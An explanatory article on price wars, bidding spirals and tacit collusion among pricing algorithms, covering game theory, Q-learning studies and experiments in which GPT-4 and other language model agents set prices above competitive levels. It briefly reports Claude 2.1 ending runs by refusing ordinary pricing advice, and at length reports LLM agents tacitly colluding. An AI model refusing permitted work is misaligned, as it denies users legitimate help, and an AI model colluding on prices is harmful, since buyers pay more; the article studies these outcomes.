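# Price wars, bidding spirals and collusion among language model agents in repeated games

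## What do price war, race to the bottom and tacit collusion mean?

Many sellers let software set their prices, and some of that software now runs on large language models, which are programs that respond to written instructions with text. Several airlines and Xianyu, China's largest second-hand marketplace, have adopted such pricing tools. When two or more of these programs sell in the same market, each responds to the others' prices. Prices may then fall until nobody earns anything, settle well above the competitive level, or go up and down without settling. Economists first described all three patterns among human sellers, and most of the terms for them come from economics.

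A price spiral can happen without language models. In April 2011 two simple programs on Amazon drove the price of an out-of-print textbook on fruit flies above 23 million dollars. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out their rules by checking the page daily. Once a day the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, which made its copy the cheapest by a small margin. Some hours later the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own the book and would have had to buy the first seller's copy to fill an order. Each exchange multiplied the price by about 1.27, and at that rate a book costing 135 dollars passes 23 million in 51 days. Neither program checked the result against what a buyer might pay. If the two factors had multiplied to less than one, the same programs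 would have pushed the price towards zero.

The two booksellers were playing a repeated game, in which the same players make the same kind of choice round after round and can react to earlier rounds. A player's best reply is the move that earns it the most, given what the others are doing. When every seller's price is a best reply to the others' prices, no seller can gain by changing its own price alone, and game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium price of a game played for a single round. The monopoly price is the one that would maximise the sellers' combined profit, as a single owner of them all would want.

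Undercutting means pricing just below a rival to take its customers. A price war is a series of price cuts by rival sellers that lowers every seller's profit. "Race to the bottom" is a wider term for any sequence in which each step benefits the player who takes it, but the steps together leave all the players worse off. The steps can be price cuts, cheaper materials or skipped safety checks. In an escalation, each move prompts a stronger or costlier one, as when two bidders keep raising their offers for the same advertising slot.

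Collusion is explicit when sellers agree to fix prices or market shares. It is tacit when prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement or message. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) describes a case of each. In the explicit case, online poster retailers in the UK formed a cartel and used simple pricing software to carry it out on Amazon. In the tacit case, margins rose 28% in German towns with two competing petrol stations after both stations adopted pricing software, with no sign of an agreement. Stations without a local rival showed no such change. The law treats the two kinds of collusion differently. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) writes in *AI and collusion* (2026) that the statutory ban applies only where conduct amounts to an agreement or "concerted practice". The regulator may still be able to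 act through a market investigation, where it need not decide whether an understanding was tacit or explicit.

Many economists use "collusion" more strictly. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, require both high prices and a reward-punishment strategy, in which sellers respond to a rival's price cut with low prices for some time and to its restraint with high ones. They require the strategy because earlier researchers had found that learning programs held back output, and so kept prices up, even when the programs had no memory of past rounds and could not have punished anyone. Programs without memory held back more than those with it. That looks like a failure to learn the profitable move, and a seller will sooner or later replace software that misses profits, but has no reason to replace it if the high price really is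 the seller's best option. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also treats collusion as a narrower case within the broad category of prices above the competitive level. Price data alone can establish only that prices are above that level.

### The market in most of the experiments

In Bertrand competition, sellers choose prices and buyers decide how much to buy. In Cournot competition, sellers choose quantities, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. The two models can give very different prices when the goods are identical. Suppose buyers take 10 − *P* units in total at price *P*, and each unit costs 1 to make. A single seller would charge 5.50. Two Cournot sellers make 3 units each in equilibrium, and the price is 4. Two Bertrand sellers charge 1, the cost of a unit, because at any higher price either of them could take the whole market by charging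 slightly less.

Real goods are seldom identical. Some buyers prefer one brand, or one shop's delivery times, and will pay a bit more for it. With such differentiated goods a small cut wins some of the rival's customers and not all of them, so the competitive price stays above cost. Most experiments with language model sellers use one market of this sort. Calvano and colleagues set it up for Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, then put language models into it. Its demand formula, known as logit, gives seller *i* the following share of the buyers:

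$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(a-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here *p* is a seller's price, *n* is the number of sellers and *a* is product quality, set at 2 for every seller. The outside option *a*₀, set at 0, stands for buying nothing. Differentiation, *μ*, is 0.25. The closer it is to zero, the more alike the products are and the more customers a small price cut attracts. Each unit costs *c* = 1 to make, so a seller earns (*p* − *c*) × *q* in a round.

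Both benchmark prices follow from the formula. A seller on its own raises its price until the extra margin no longer makes up for the customers it loses, which happens at *p* − *c* = *μ*/(1 − *q*). A joint owner of all the products loses no sales when a customer switches between them, only when one stops buying, so it raises prices further, to *p* − *c* = *μ*/*s*, where *s* is the share of buyers who purchase nothing. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out that the model includes an outside option because without one *s* would be zero and the monopoly price would have no limit.

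| | Two sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| Monopoly price | 1.93 | 2.05 |
| Profit per seller at the competitive price | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Profit per seller at the monopoly price | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Buyers who purchase nothing, competitive / monopoly | 6% / 27% | 2% / 24% |

More sellers push the competitive price down, because each has a smaller share of sales to protect. They also raise the monopoly price slightly, because buyers with more choice are less likely to buy nothing. With four sellers, the gain from colluding is therefore larger, and so is the temptation to cheat. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) calculates what happens when one seller drops its price to 1.50 while its three rivals stay at 2.05. That seller's profit for the round rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and each rival's falls to 0.08.

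Whether cheating is profitable in the long run depends on a player's patience, or discount factor, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that the player gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. For example, two sellers might both charge the monopoly price, with each ready to switch permanently to the competitive price if the other ever cuts. The most profitable cut earns a seller about 0.41 instead of 0.34 for one round, a gain of 0.07, but then costs it 0.11 in every later round. With a discount factor *δ*, those later losses are worth 0.11 × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) today, which exceeds the gain once *δ* is above roughly 0.4. Calvano and colleagues report the same threshold.

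### One turn of a pricing agent

A pricing agent in these experiments is a short program wrapped around a language model. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program has to include all the information about the market in the prompt it sends each round. In Fish and colleagues' design, the prompt first tells the model in everyday language to set prices that maximise the user's profit in the long run. It then gives the cost of a unit and a price ceiling meant to prevent absurdly high prices. Next is a table of the last 100 rounds, with every seller's price and the agent's own sales and profit. The table is followed by the plans and insights the model wrote for itself in the previous round, and then by instructions for the reply.

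The model writes its reasoning first, then new plans and insights, and finally a price. All the sellers do this at the same time, so none sees a rival's new price until the round ends. The experimenters' program then uses the demand formula to calculate sales and profits, adds them to each agent's table, and starts the next round. A run lasts 300 rounds.

Fish and colleagues deliberately left the demand formula out of the prompt, so the agents have to infer from the table how buyers respond. They also chose not to tell the agents that the rival is a computer, that price wars are bad or that a price cut calls for a response, and the agents cannot send each other messages. The researchers multiplied all sales by 100 because they thought a language model would understand 80.4 units sold better than 0.804. They also varied the size of the currency unit, since a model might treat a price of 1.50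 differently from one of 15.

Lee's agents have a simpler version of the same turn. Their table covers 20 rounds, the plan and the insight can each be up to 40 words, and Lee set the models' reasoning to the lowest level that each provider allows. A sample prompt in Lee's paper shows a seller in round 27 whose earlier plan was to hold its price at 2.10 and match any rival that dropped below 2.00. That plan is a small reward-punishment strategy. Such notes may not drive the price, because a model's stated reasons can differ from whatever produced its answer.

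An agent's set-up consists of its prompt, the history it is shown, its memory, the form of its output and how often it acts. Two agents that run on the same model can have quite different set-ups.

### Measuring the outcome, and who pays for it

A raw price means little without the benchmarks, so researchers put results on a scale between them. The profit index, which Calvano and colleagues introduced for this market, is

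$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

where the numerator starts from the sellers' average profit, *N* marks the profit at the competitive price and *M* the profit at the monopoly price. Zero is the competitive outcome and 1 is full monopoly profit. The price index does the same with prices. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) gives a worked case with two sellers, whose average price was 1.6461. That is 0.1732 above the competitive price of 1.4729, on an interval 0.4521 long, for a price index of 0.38.

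A low profit index can mean that sellers charge too little or that they charge far too much, because profit peaks at the monopoly price and falls on both sides of it. The table applies the formulas to four sellers who all charge the same price. Buyers' surplus measures how much better off buyers are than if they bought nothing, and the last column is the sum of that surplus and all four sellers' profits.

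| Price | Profit per seller | Profit index | Price index | Buyers' surplus | Buyers and sellers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (below cost) | −0.02 | −0.89 | −0.60 | 1.45 | 1.35 |
| 1.14 (price war) | 0.03 | −0.39 | −0.26 | 1.21 | 1.35 |
| 1.33 (competitive) | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| 3.00 (above monopoly) | 0.03 | −0.40 | 2.31 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

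The profit index is nearly the same at a price of 1.14 as at 3.00, though buyers do very well at the lower price and get almost nothing at the higher one. Prices in some of Lee's markets did settle at exactly 3.00 and stay there. Lee therefore reports both indices and also sorts every run into a category.

On these numbers, a price war transfers money from sellers to buyers with almost no overall loss. Collusion reverses the transfer and reduces the total. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price costs buyers 0.66 and earns the four sellers an extra 0.48 in total. The remaining 0.18 is the value of sales that no longer happen. Prices above the monopoly level leave both buyers and sellers worse off.

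When prices fall below cost, the formula still shows buyers gaining, but it assumes that all four sellers stay in business and that quality never changes. If losses drive some sellers out, those who remain can raise their prices, and if sellers save money by making a worse product, the lower quality offsets some of the buyers' gain. Competition on something other than price can be wasteful from the start. If each of the four sellers charges the competitive price and spends 0.10 a round on advertising that only cancels out the others', all four lose money and buyers are no better off.

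Regret measures how much more a seller would have earned with the best alternative choice, holding its rivals' observed moves fixed. At the competitive price, regret is zero by definition. At the monopoly price with four sellers, it is at least 0.14 a round, the extra profit from cutting the price to 1.50 in Lee's example. A seller in a stable cartel therefore shows high regret even if it is behaving sensibly, because the calculation leaves out the retaliation that a price cut would bring.

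## When do step-by-step best replies push prices down, up or in circles?

Suppose all four sellers in the logit market charge the monopoly price of 2.054. Each then switches to the price that would earn it the most if the other three kept their prices. Each rival adds 0.81 to the denominator of the demand formula, so three rivals and the outside option add up to 3.42. A seller that drops to 1.605 raises its own term to 4.86 and its share of buyers to 0.587. Its margin of 0.605 satisfies the rule *p* − *c* = *μ*/(1 − *q*), and it can expect a profit of 0.355 instead of 0.201. But the other three sellers make the same calculation, so all four move to 1.605 together and earn 0.144 each. The table shows the results of repeating this calculation, starting each round from the previous round's prices.

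| Round | Price all four set | Profit each would earn if its rivals had not moved | Profit each does earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.054 | – | 0.201 |
| 1 | 1.605 | 0.355 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 1.416 | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 1.354 | 0.104 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 1.337 | 0.087 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 1.333 | 0.083 | 0.082 |

Each cut looks profitable to the seller making it, but after five rounds each seller has lost 60% of its profit. The cuts get smaller because each round closes 60% to 75% of the remaining gap to the competitive price of 1.331, where a seller's best reply is to keep its price unchanged. Sellers who start below that price raise their prices by the same rule, going from 0.90 to 1.27, then 1.32, then 1.33.

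The rule also limits how low or high a short-sighted seller will price. Because 1 − *q* is never more than 1, the best margin is never less than *μ*, so no best reply is below 1.25 even if the rivals give their goods away. The highest best reply is 1.80, which applies when the rivals charge so much that nobody buys from them. Sellers who each maximise this round's profit therefore cannot explain a price war at 1.14 or a steady price of 2.05 or 3.00. As products become more alike, *μ* shrinks and the lowest possible best reply falls towards cost, but not below it.

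Sellers can still price below cost for other reasons. One is error, as when a program follows a fixed rule without checking the result or misjudges how buyers respond. Another is predation, where a seller accepts losses to drive rivals out. If all four sellers charge 0.90, each loses 0.025 a round and forgoes the 0.082 it could have earned at the competitive price. If the price war drives out two of them, the survivors can each earn 0.22 a round at the two-seller competitive price. They then make up for ten rounds of war in about eight rounds of peace, if nobody new enters. A third cause is money already committed, which the dollar auction below illustrates.

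### What patience changes

A seller who cares about later rounds has to set the 0.355 from a cut against what its rivals will do next. Take again the case where any cut sends all the sellers to the competitive price for ever. Economists call this strategy grim trigger, and Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use it in their model of two sellers. Write *π*ᴰ for the profit from the cut, *π*ᴹ for the monopoly profit and *π*ᴺ for the competitive one. Staying at the monopoly price is at least as good as cutting when

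$$\frac{\pi^{M}}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \pi^{D} + \frac{\delta\,\pi^{N}}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^{D}-\pi^{M}}{\pi^{D}-\pi^{N}}$$

With four sellers, the threshold is (0.355 − 0.201)/(0.355 − 0.082), or about 0.56. The same formula gives roughly 0.4 for two sellers, 0.49 for three and 0.75 for ten. The threshold rises because a seller in a larger cartel has a smaller share to lose and more rivals to take customers from.

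Milder punishments work only if sellers are more patient. A single round at the competitive price costs the cheater 0.12, less than the 0.15 it gained, so one round is never enough in this market, however patient the sellers are. Two rounds are enough if *δ* is above 0.74. Both punishments are credible because once the others have moved to the competitive price, no seller gains by charging a different one. A seller that stayed at 2.05 alone would earn only 0.02.

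Pricing software easily meets these thresholds. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a seller that changes its price daily has a discount factor of about 0.9999. Nearly every real pricing program therefore works in a market where collusion could be stable. The competitive price is also stable at every level of patience, as are many prices in between, so collusion will not necessarily happen. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) note in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that repeated-game theory in general identifies the outcomes players could sustain, but not which of them a given learning process will reach.

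In theory, a known last round removes the collusive outcomes. In round 300 of 300, there is no later round in which to punish anyone, so every seller cuts its price, and the competitive price is the only equilibrium. Sellers in round 299 know that round 300 will be competitive whatever they do, so they gain nothing by keeping prices high and cut then too. The same reasoning applies to round 298 and so on back to the first round. This argument requires every seller to work through all 300 steps and trust the others to do so. If one seller thinks a rival might hold its price for a while, holding can be the better choice until near the end.

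Sellers cannot reason backward from the last round if they do not know which round that is. If the market continues after each round with probability *w*, they weight the next round's profit by *δ* × *w* instead of *δ*. Four sellers who do not discount money could then sustain the monopoly price if *w* is above 0.56, or an expected length of just over two rounds. The agents in Lee's experiment read in their prompt that the game lasts an unknown number of rounds, so they have no final round to reason back from.

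### Prices that fall and jump back

In the four-seller market, best replies settle because a small price cut wins only a few customers. When goods are identical, a small cut can win every customer, and prices may cycle without settling. Francis Edgeworth described such cycles in the 1890s for sellers with limited capacity. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that they can also arise between two forward-looking sellers. In their model, as Calvano and colleagues summarise it, the sellers take turns setting prices, each price lasts two periods, and each seller considers only its rival's current price.

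The earlier Bertrand example, with demand of 10 − *P* and a unit cost of 1, shows how a cycle runs. Suppose prices move in steps of 0.10 and one seller charges 5.50. The other takes the whole market at 5.40 and earns 20.24 in that period. The first seller replies with 5.30 and earns 20.21, and the undercutting continues. At 1.10 the seller with the lower price earns only 0.89, and a further cut to 1.00 would reduce that profit to zero.

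One seller then gains by jumping back to 5.50. It sells nothing for two periods, but it gives up almost no profit, and its rival will follow by raising its price to 5.40, because it earns 20.24 there and only 0.89 by staying at 1.10. The first seller can then undercut at 5.30, and the cycle starts again. Each seller would prefer the other to jump first, since the one that follows gets the first sales at a high price, so prices can stay at the bottom for some time. The 1988 model also has equilibria in which the price can stay steady near the monopoly level.

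Buyers in such a market see a long run of small price cuts and then one large rise. An observer would report a price war after seeing only the cuts, but might suspect collusion after seeing only the rise. Bichler and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in some of their markets with language model sellers, where one agent repeatedly returned to a high price and the other priced below it.

### Two ways to spiral upwards

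In the logit market, if all three rivals raise their prices by 0.10 from the competitive level, a seller's best reply rises by only 0.03, so the disturbance dies out. The programs used by the two Amazon booksellers in 2011 did not choose best replies. They passed on every price change in full and added about 27% with each exchange, so only a price of zero could have stayed the same.

According to Eisen's account, the price peaked on 18 April, and by the next day the first seller's price had fallen to $106.23. The second seller's price soon fell to $134.97, so its program was evidently still applying the same multiplier. Eisen supposes that a person had noticed the price and stepped in. Used copies were on sale from $35.54 throughout.

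Bidders in the dollar auction can end up paying more than the prize is worth even when they calculate each bid. Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, proposed an auction for a dollar bill in which the highest bidder pays and gets the dollar, and the second-highest bidder also pays but gets nothing. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) considers the point where one bidder has offered 95 cents and the other a dollar. The first bidder would lose 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by winning at $1.05. If it bids $1.05, the second bidder would lose $1.00 by stopping, but only 10 cents by winning at $1.10, so it bids again too.

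Whether another bid is wise depends on the chance that the rival will give up. Raising a bid from 95 cents to $1.05 adds 10 cents to the outlay for a chance at a dollar, so it pays if the rival is at least 10% likely to stop. The calculation is the same at five dollars, because the money already bid is gone either way. It therefore gives bidders no reason to stop at a dollar or at any other amount. Shubik, quoted by Conversable Economist, advised running the auction at a party "when spirits are high", before the guests start to calculate.

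A bidder who looked ahead before the first bid would foresee all this. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, prove that no equilibrium of the original game brings in more than a dollar on average, contrary to Shubik's conjecture. Anyone can stay out and lose nothing, so bidders who judge the odds correctly cannot lose on average. Suppose two bidders outbid each other by five cents at a time, and each has a 10% chance of giving up on each of their turns. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and the auctioneer collects 95 cents on average, though a single auction can run to several dollars. Repeated losses in such contests therefore suggest that bidders misjudged their rivals at the start, even though continuing to bid may be reasonable once two bids are in.

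### High prices without threats

Until recently, when prices stayed high without an agreement, economists mainly explained it by saying that sellers would punish a price cut or had not noticed that a cut would be profitable. Neither explanation fits some cases found in work on learning programs whose regret, averaged over the rounds, shrinks to zero whatever their rivals do. Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, distinguish two kinds of regret. External regret compares the seller's actual profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round. Swap regret compares it with what the seller would have earned by replacing each price it charged with the best alternative to that price, such as charging 0.70 every time it had charged 0.80.

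An example shows how much the difference matters. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, and a buyer takes one unit a round from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1. If the prices tie, the sellers split the sale. Suppose both sellers always charge the same price, but that price varies from round to round. In 37% of rounds the price is 1, and in the rest it is between 0.37 and 1. For any *t* in that range, the chance that the price is at least *t* is 0.37/*t*. The average price is then 0.74, and each seller earns 0.37 a round on average.

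No single fixed price would have earned a seller more than it actually earned, so its external regret is zero. For example, a fixed price of 0.50 would have undercut its rival in 74% of rounds and earned 0.37 per round on average, and a price of 0.90 would have undercut it in 41% of rounds and earned about the same. Its swap regret is large, though, because in each round where it charged 1, it got half the sale and earned 0.50, when 0.99 would have won the whole sale.

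Maiti and colleagues prove that, for any demand that does not rise with price, two programs with vanishing external regret can keep prices high, but two with vanishing swap regret cannot. If a seller often charged well above cost, it could earn more by replacing that price with a lower one, so profits fall to the value of a single price step. A pair with one program of each kind may still keep prices high. With three or more sellers, two with vanishing swap regret are enough to bring the price down for everyone. The profits that programs with only vanishing external regret can sustain also shrink quickly as sellers are added, and in the paper's calculations they are negligible with more than five sellers. Some proposals for auditing live markets build on these results.

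The first of these proofs shows that high prices are possible, but gives little evidence of how often they occur. Its example requires the two sellers' prices to move together, which common learning methods do not usually produce. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices reach the competitive level when both sellers use a method from a large family of standard ones. Methods in this family favour whichever price would have done best against the rival's average past behaviour.

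Experiments mostly support this. Bichler and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of seven standard learning programs, including each program with itself, in a market with identical goods. After ten million rounds, prices had reached the competitive region in 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't include UCB, a method that tries whichever price has the highest optimistic estimate of profit. When two copies of UCB competed, prices stayed close to the ceiling. Earlier work on similar programs suggests this is probably because two copies of one program experiment in step, so neither learns what it would gain by undercutting alone.

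The main result of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues concerns sellers who use different methods. The first seller installs a program with vanishing regret of either kind, and the second then looks for a pricing policy that earns well against it. Any policy that earns the second seller at least as much as random pricing leads to prices within a constant factor of the monopoly level. The policy can even ignore the first seller's prices, in which case it cannot include a threat to retaliate.

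Suppose the second seller draws its price at random each round from the price pattern in the example, with very slightly more weight at the top. Every fixed price now earns the first seller about 0.37, but a price just under 1 earns a little more than the others, so its program learns to charge that. The second seller undercuts it in 63% of rounds and also earns 0.37 on average, so buyers pay 0.74. The second seller has high swap regret, because whenever it charged 0.50 it could have charged nearly 1 and still made the sale. Raising those prices would be a mistake, however, because the first seller's program would soon learn to undercut them.

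If the first seller's program has vanishing swap regret, the two sellers' programs can form an equilibrium in which neither seller would gain by changing its program. This undermines the claim that high prices must come from either punishment or poor optimisation. It also means that a rule against programs that retaliate would miss some of the harm to buyers. The proof assumes that one seller commits to its program for a long time while the other adapts to it, so it doesn't apply if both keep revising their programs.

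### What Q-learning programs do, and why economists disagree about it

Most of the evidence that programs can learn to punish comes from Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues gave each of two selling programs a table with 225 rows, one for every pair of prices they might have charged in the last round, and 15 columns, one for every price the program could charge next. Each cell held an estimate of the long-run profit from that choice. The program usually picked the price with the highest estimate in the current row, but sometimes picked one at random, which it did less often over time. With mid-range settings, the choices stopped changing after 850,000 rounds on average.

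By then the sellers' profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on how fast they learned and how long they experimented. In the main configuration it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. About a quarter of the seller pairs alternated between two sets of prices instead of settling on steady ones, and 12% went through longer cycles, with somewhat lower profits.

Several findings suggested that the sellers were acting strategically. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, just under the threshold for two sellers, the index fell to 0.16, and rounding to the available prices could account for most of what remained. They also forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. When both sellers had settled at 1.78, the other seller dropped to about 1.54 in the next round, and prices were usually back to normal within five to seven rounds. In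 more than 95% of sessions, the seller that made the cut lost money by it.

Critics responded that the programs had explored too little. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices became competitive when short-sighted programs updated their estimates for every price after each round, not just the one they had charged. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues argued in reply, in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), that those programs explored mechanically, and that programs which explore at random do learn real collusive strategies. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accept that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design. They use the rate and manner of exploration to distinguish these cases from real collusion.

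The most thorough test so far supports the critics' view of the programs' strategies, but it still finds high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market and then switched learning off. They reproduced both the high prices, with a mean price index of 0.67, and the apparent punishment. A forced price cut lost money in 92% of pairs. But when they forced a seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices then returned just as before. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible starting points led back to the same prices or the same cycle. A return to high prices after a cut is therefore weak evidence of punishment, because most of these pairs return to their earlier pricing after any disturbance.

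They also matched the programs with new partners from other training runs, and the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues found a similar result in 2020 with learning left on. Profits fell at first, then partly recovered as the new partners adapted. The programs seem to learn pricing behavior that is specific to one pair and does not carry over to new partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched the programs with a scripted rival that would keep its price high until the first price cut and then punish forever, 77% of the programs undercut it within four rounds.

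Estimates of how much a program could gain by exploiting its partner differ widely. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each program's actual partner and found that it earned 17.5% more on average than the program's own strategy. In five pairs trained to the original stopping rule, it still earned 10.4% more. Calvano and colleagues had put the average loss at 0.2% in their main configuration and saw very little scope for exploiting the programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the older figure covers only a single changed price, after which the seller returns to its learned strategy. But the 2020 paper describes the figure as a comparison with the best response, so the gap is not fully explained. If the larger figures are right, a cleverer rival could profitably disrupt most of these pairs, and the high prices last only because neither program ever tries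 the more profitable plan.

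## What do language model sellers do when they can see only prices?

The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues needed 850,000 rounds of practice, and their high prices largely collapsed when the programs were paired with new partners. Few shops could train pricing software that way in a live market. A language model is already trained and can set a price from written instructions on its first day. Fish and colleagues therefore asked whether two such models would also reach high prices, and how soon.

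Five models each first ran a shop without a rival, as a test of whether they could price at all. Each had up to three runs of 300 rounds. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 found the monopoly price, and it did so in all three runs. From round 101 on, it earned 99% of the maximum profit in 96% of rounds. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 ended two of its runs within six rounds by refusing to give pricing advice.

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024. Two GPT-4 agents competed in the two-seller market for 300 rounds, with no contact except through prices. The researchers compared two versions of the opening instruction, P1 and P2. Both tell the agent to put long-run profit first and to explore many strategies. P1, the profit prompt, then repeats the goal: "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2, the undercutting prompt, suggests trying risky or aggressive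 options and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Each prompt had 21 runs, and both agents in a run used the same prompt. Over the last 50 rounds, agents with the undercutting prompt charged 1.69 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93, for a price index of 0.48. They earned 0.286 a round each, for a profit index of 0.55. Agents with the profit prompt charged clearly more, in some runs more than the monopoly price, and their combined profits came close to the monopoly level.

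The sentence about undercutting in the undercutting prompt must have its effect through emphasis, because it told the model nothing it didn't already know. Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether a price below the competitor's typically sells more, and under each prompt the answer was yes in 20 out of 20 trials. A shop owner choosing between the two prompts would have little reason to expect one of them to cost buyers more.

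### Variations and repetitions

Prices also stayed above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues changed the market. In one variation, demand shifted slightly at random each round. In another, one seller had a better product, which it sold at a higher price and for more profit. The gap between the two prompts was statistically weaker there, and each prompt had only 12 runs. The same team found that wording had a similar effect in auctions, which a later section covers.

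A third variation paired an agent using the profit prompt with one using the undercutting prompt. Both charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the undercutting prompt charged less than its rival and earned more. The rival set a lower price than it would have against another agent with the profit prompt, but the reduction was too small to equalize their profits. A seller that expects its rival to use the profit prompt may therefore prefer the undercutting one. Both agents ran on GPT-4, so this variation does not show what happens when a language model competes with a different kind of program.

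Fish and colleagues also told agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. In 12 runs with this addition to the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.685, almost the same as without it. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem, because the researchers did not tell the agents how impatient to be. A seller with a discount factor of 0.99 also prefers earlier profit, and two sellers can sustain the monopoly price at any discount factor above roughly 0.4.

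GPT-4 is now an old model, so in February 2026 the team repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, using a high level of reasoning and a newer form of memory. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. Average profit was 0.272, for a profit index of 0.43, and median profit was 0.292. The average price was above its median and the average profit was below its median, which suggests that in a few runs the sellers set prices so high that they lost sales. The team did not repeat the undercutting prompt with GPT-5.2.

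Results for other models vary widely, and knowing which model is used is not enough to predict its prices. *EconEvals* (2025), by Fish, Gonczarowski, Shorrer and two co-authors, tested seven models in the same market, but with agents that fetch their data and notes through software tools. GPT-4o had the highest price index, 0.71, and GPT-5 the lowest, 0.04. Yet GPT-5 reached a profit index of 0.56 in the two-seller market of Lee and Park's *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), where each agent saw only the last prices and its cumulative profit.

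*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) is the closest independent repetition. It kept the original prompts and market but used DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model from a different company. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, but prices were lower overall than in the original experiment. With the profit prompt, 76% of 21 runs ended above the competitive price and about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, only 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it. The original finding that both prompts lead to high prices therefore did not carry over to DeepSeek's model.

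*Policing an Invisible Handshake*, by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues at the consultancy Keystone, found no lasting high prices. The researchers gave the profit prompt to pairs of GPT-4o and o3-mini agents and had them play for 3,000 rounds, with eight runs per model. Prices drifted down to the competitive level. The o3-mini agents, which reason at length before answering, reached it in 500 to 700 rounds. GPT-4o took longer and in some runs had not reached it by the end. The researchers call their experiment small. They suggest that smarter models react faster to a rival and so compete prices down sooner.

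| Model and prompt | Experiment | Runs and rounds | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | Fish and colleagues | 21 × 300 | 1.69 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | Fish and colleagues | 21 × 300 | 1.79 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit prompt | Garra | 7 × 300 | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting prompt | Garra | 7 × 300 | 1.40 | −0.17 |
| o3-mini, profit prompt | Bagaria and colleagues | 8 × 3,000 | competitive | about 0 |

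(The DeepSeek rows cover only the runs with a currency unit of 1, for which Garra gives average prices.)

Keystone changed both the model and the length of the run, so we can't tell which change brought prices down. The GPT-4o runs are hard to interpret anyway, because GPT-4o found the best price only 33% of the time when Keystone tested it without a rival. The o3-mini runs are more informative. Their prices reached the competitive level well after round 300, so an experiment that ended at round 300 could have recorded high prices that were still falling. GPT-5.2's high prices are evidence against the idea that capability alone restores competition, though nobody has shown that they would last 3,000 rounds.

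How much the difference matters to buyers depends on how often sellers set prices. 500 to 700 rounds take between one and two years if sellers set prices daily, but less than a month if they set them hourly.

### Do the agents' notes affect their prices?

To find out why prices stayed up, Fish and colleagues examined the plans that each GPT-4 agent wrote for its next round. They split the plans from all 42 main runs into 88,419 sentences and searched them for "price war" or "pricing war". Only 239 sentences, about one in 370, contained either phrase, and 60% of those came from agents with the profit prompt.

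An agent that mentions a price war might be trying to start one, so the researchers checked whether each of the 239 sentences was closer in meaning to starting a price war or avoiding one. They used software that turns a sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for sentences of similar meaning. They compared each sentence's list with the average list for four sentences such as "Avoid a price war" and the average list for four such as "Start a price war". By this measure, 221 were closer to avoidance. The method also sorted all 14 sentences in a validation test correctly, but the test was easy because eight of them were the sentences used to define the two averages.

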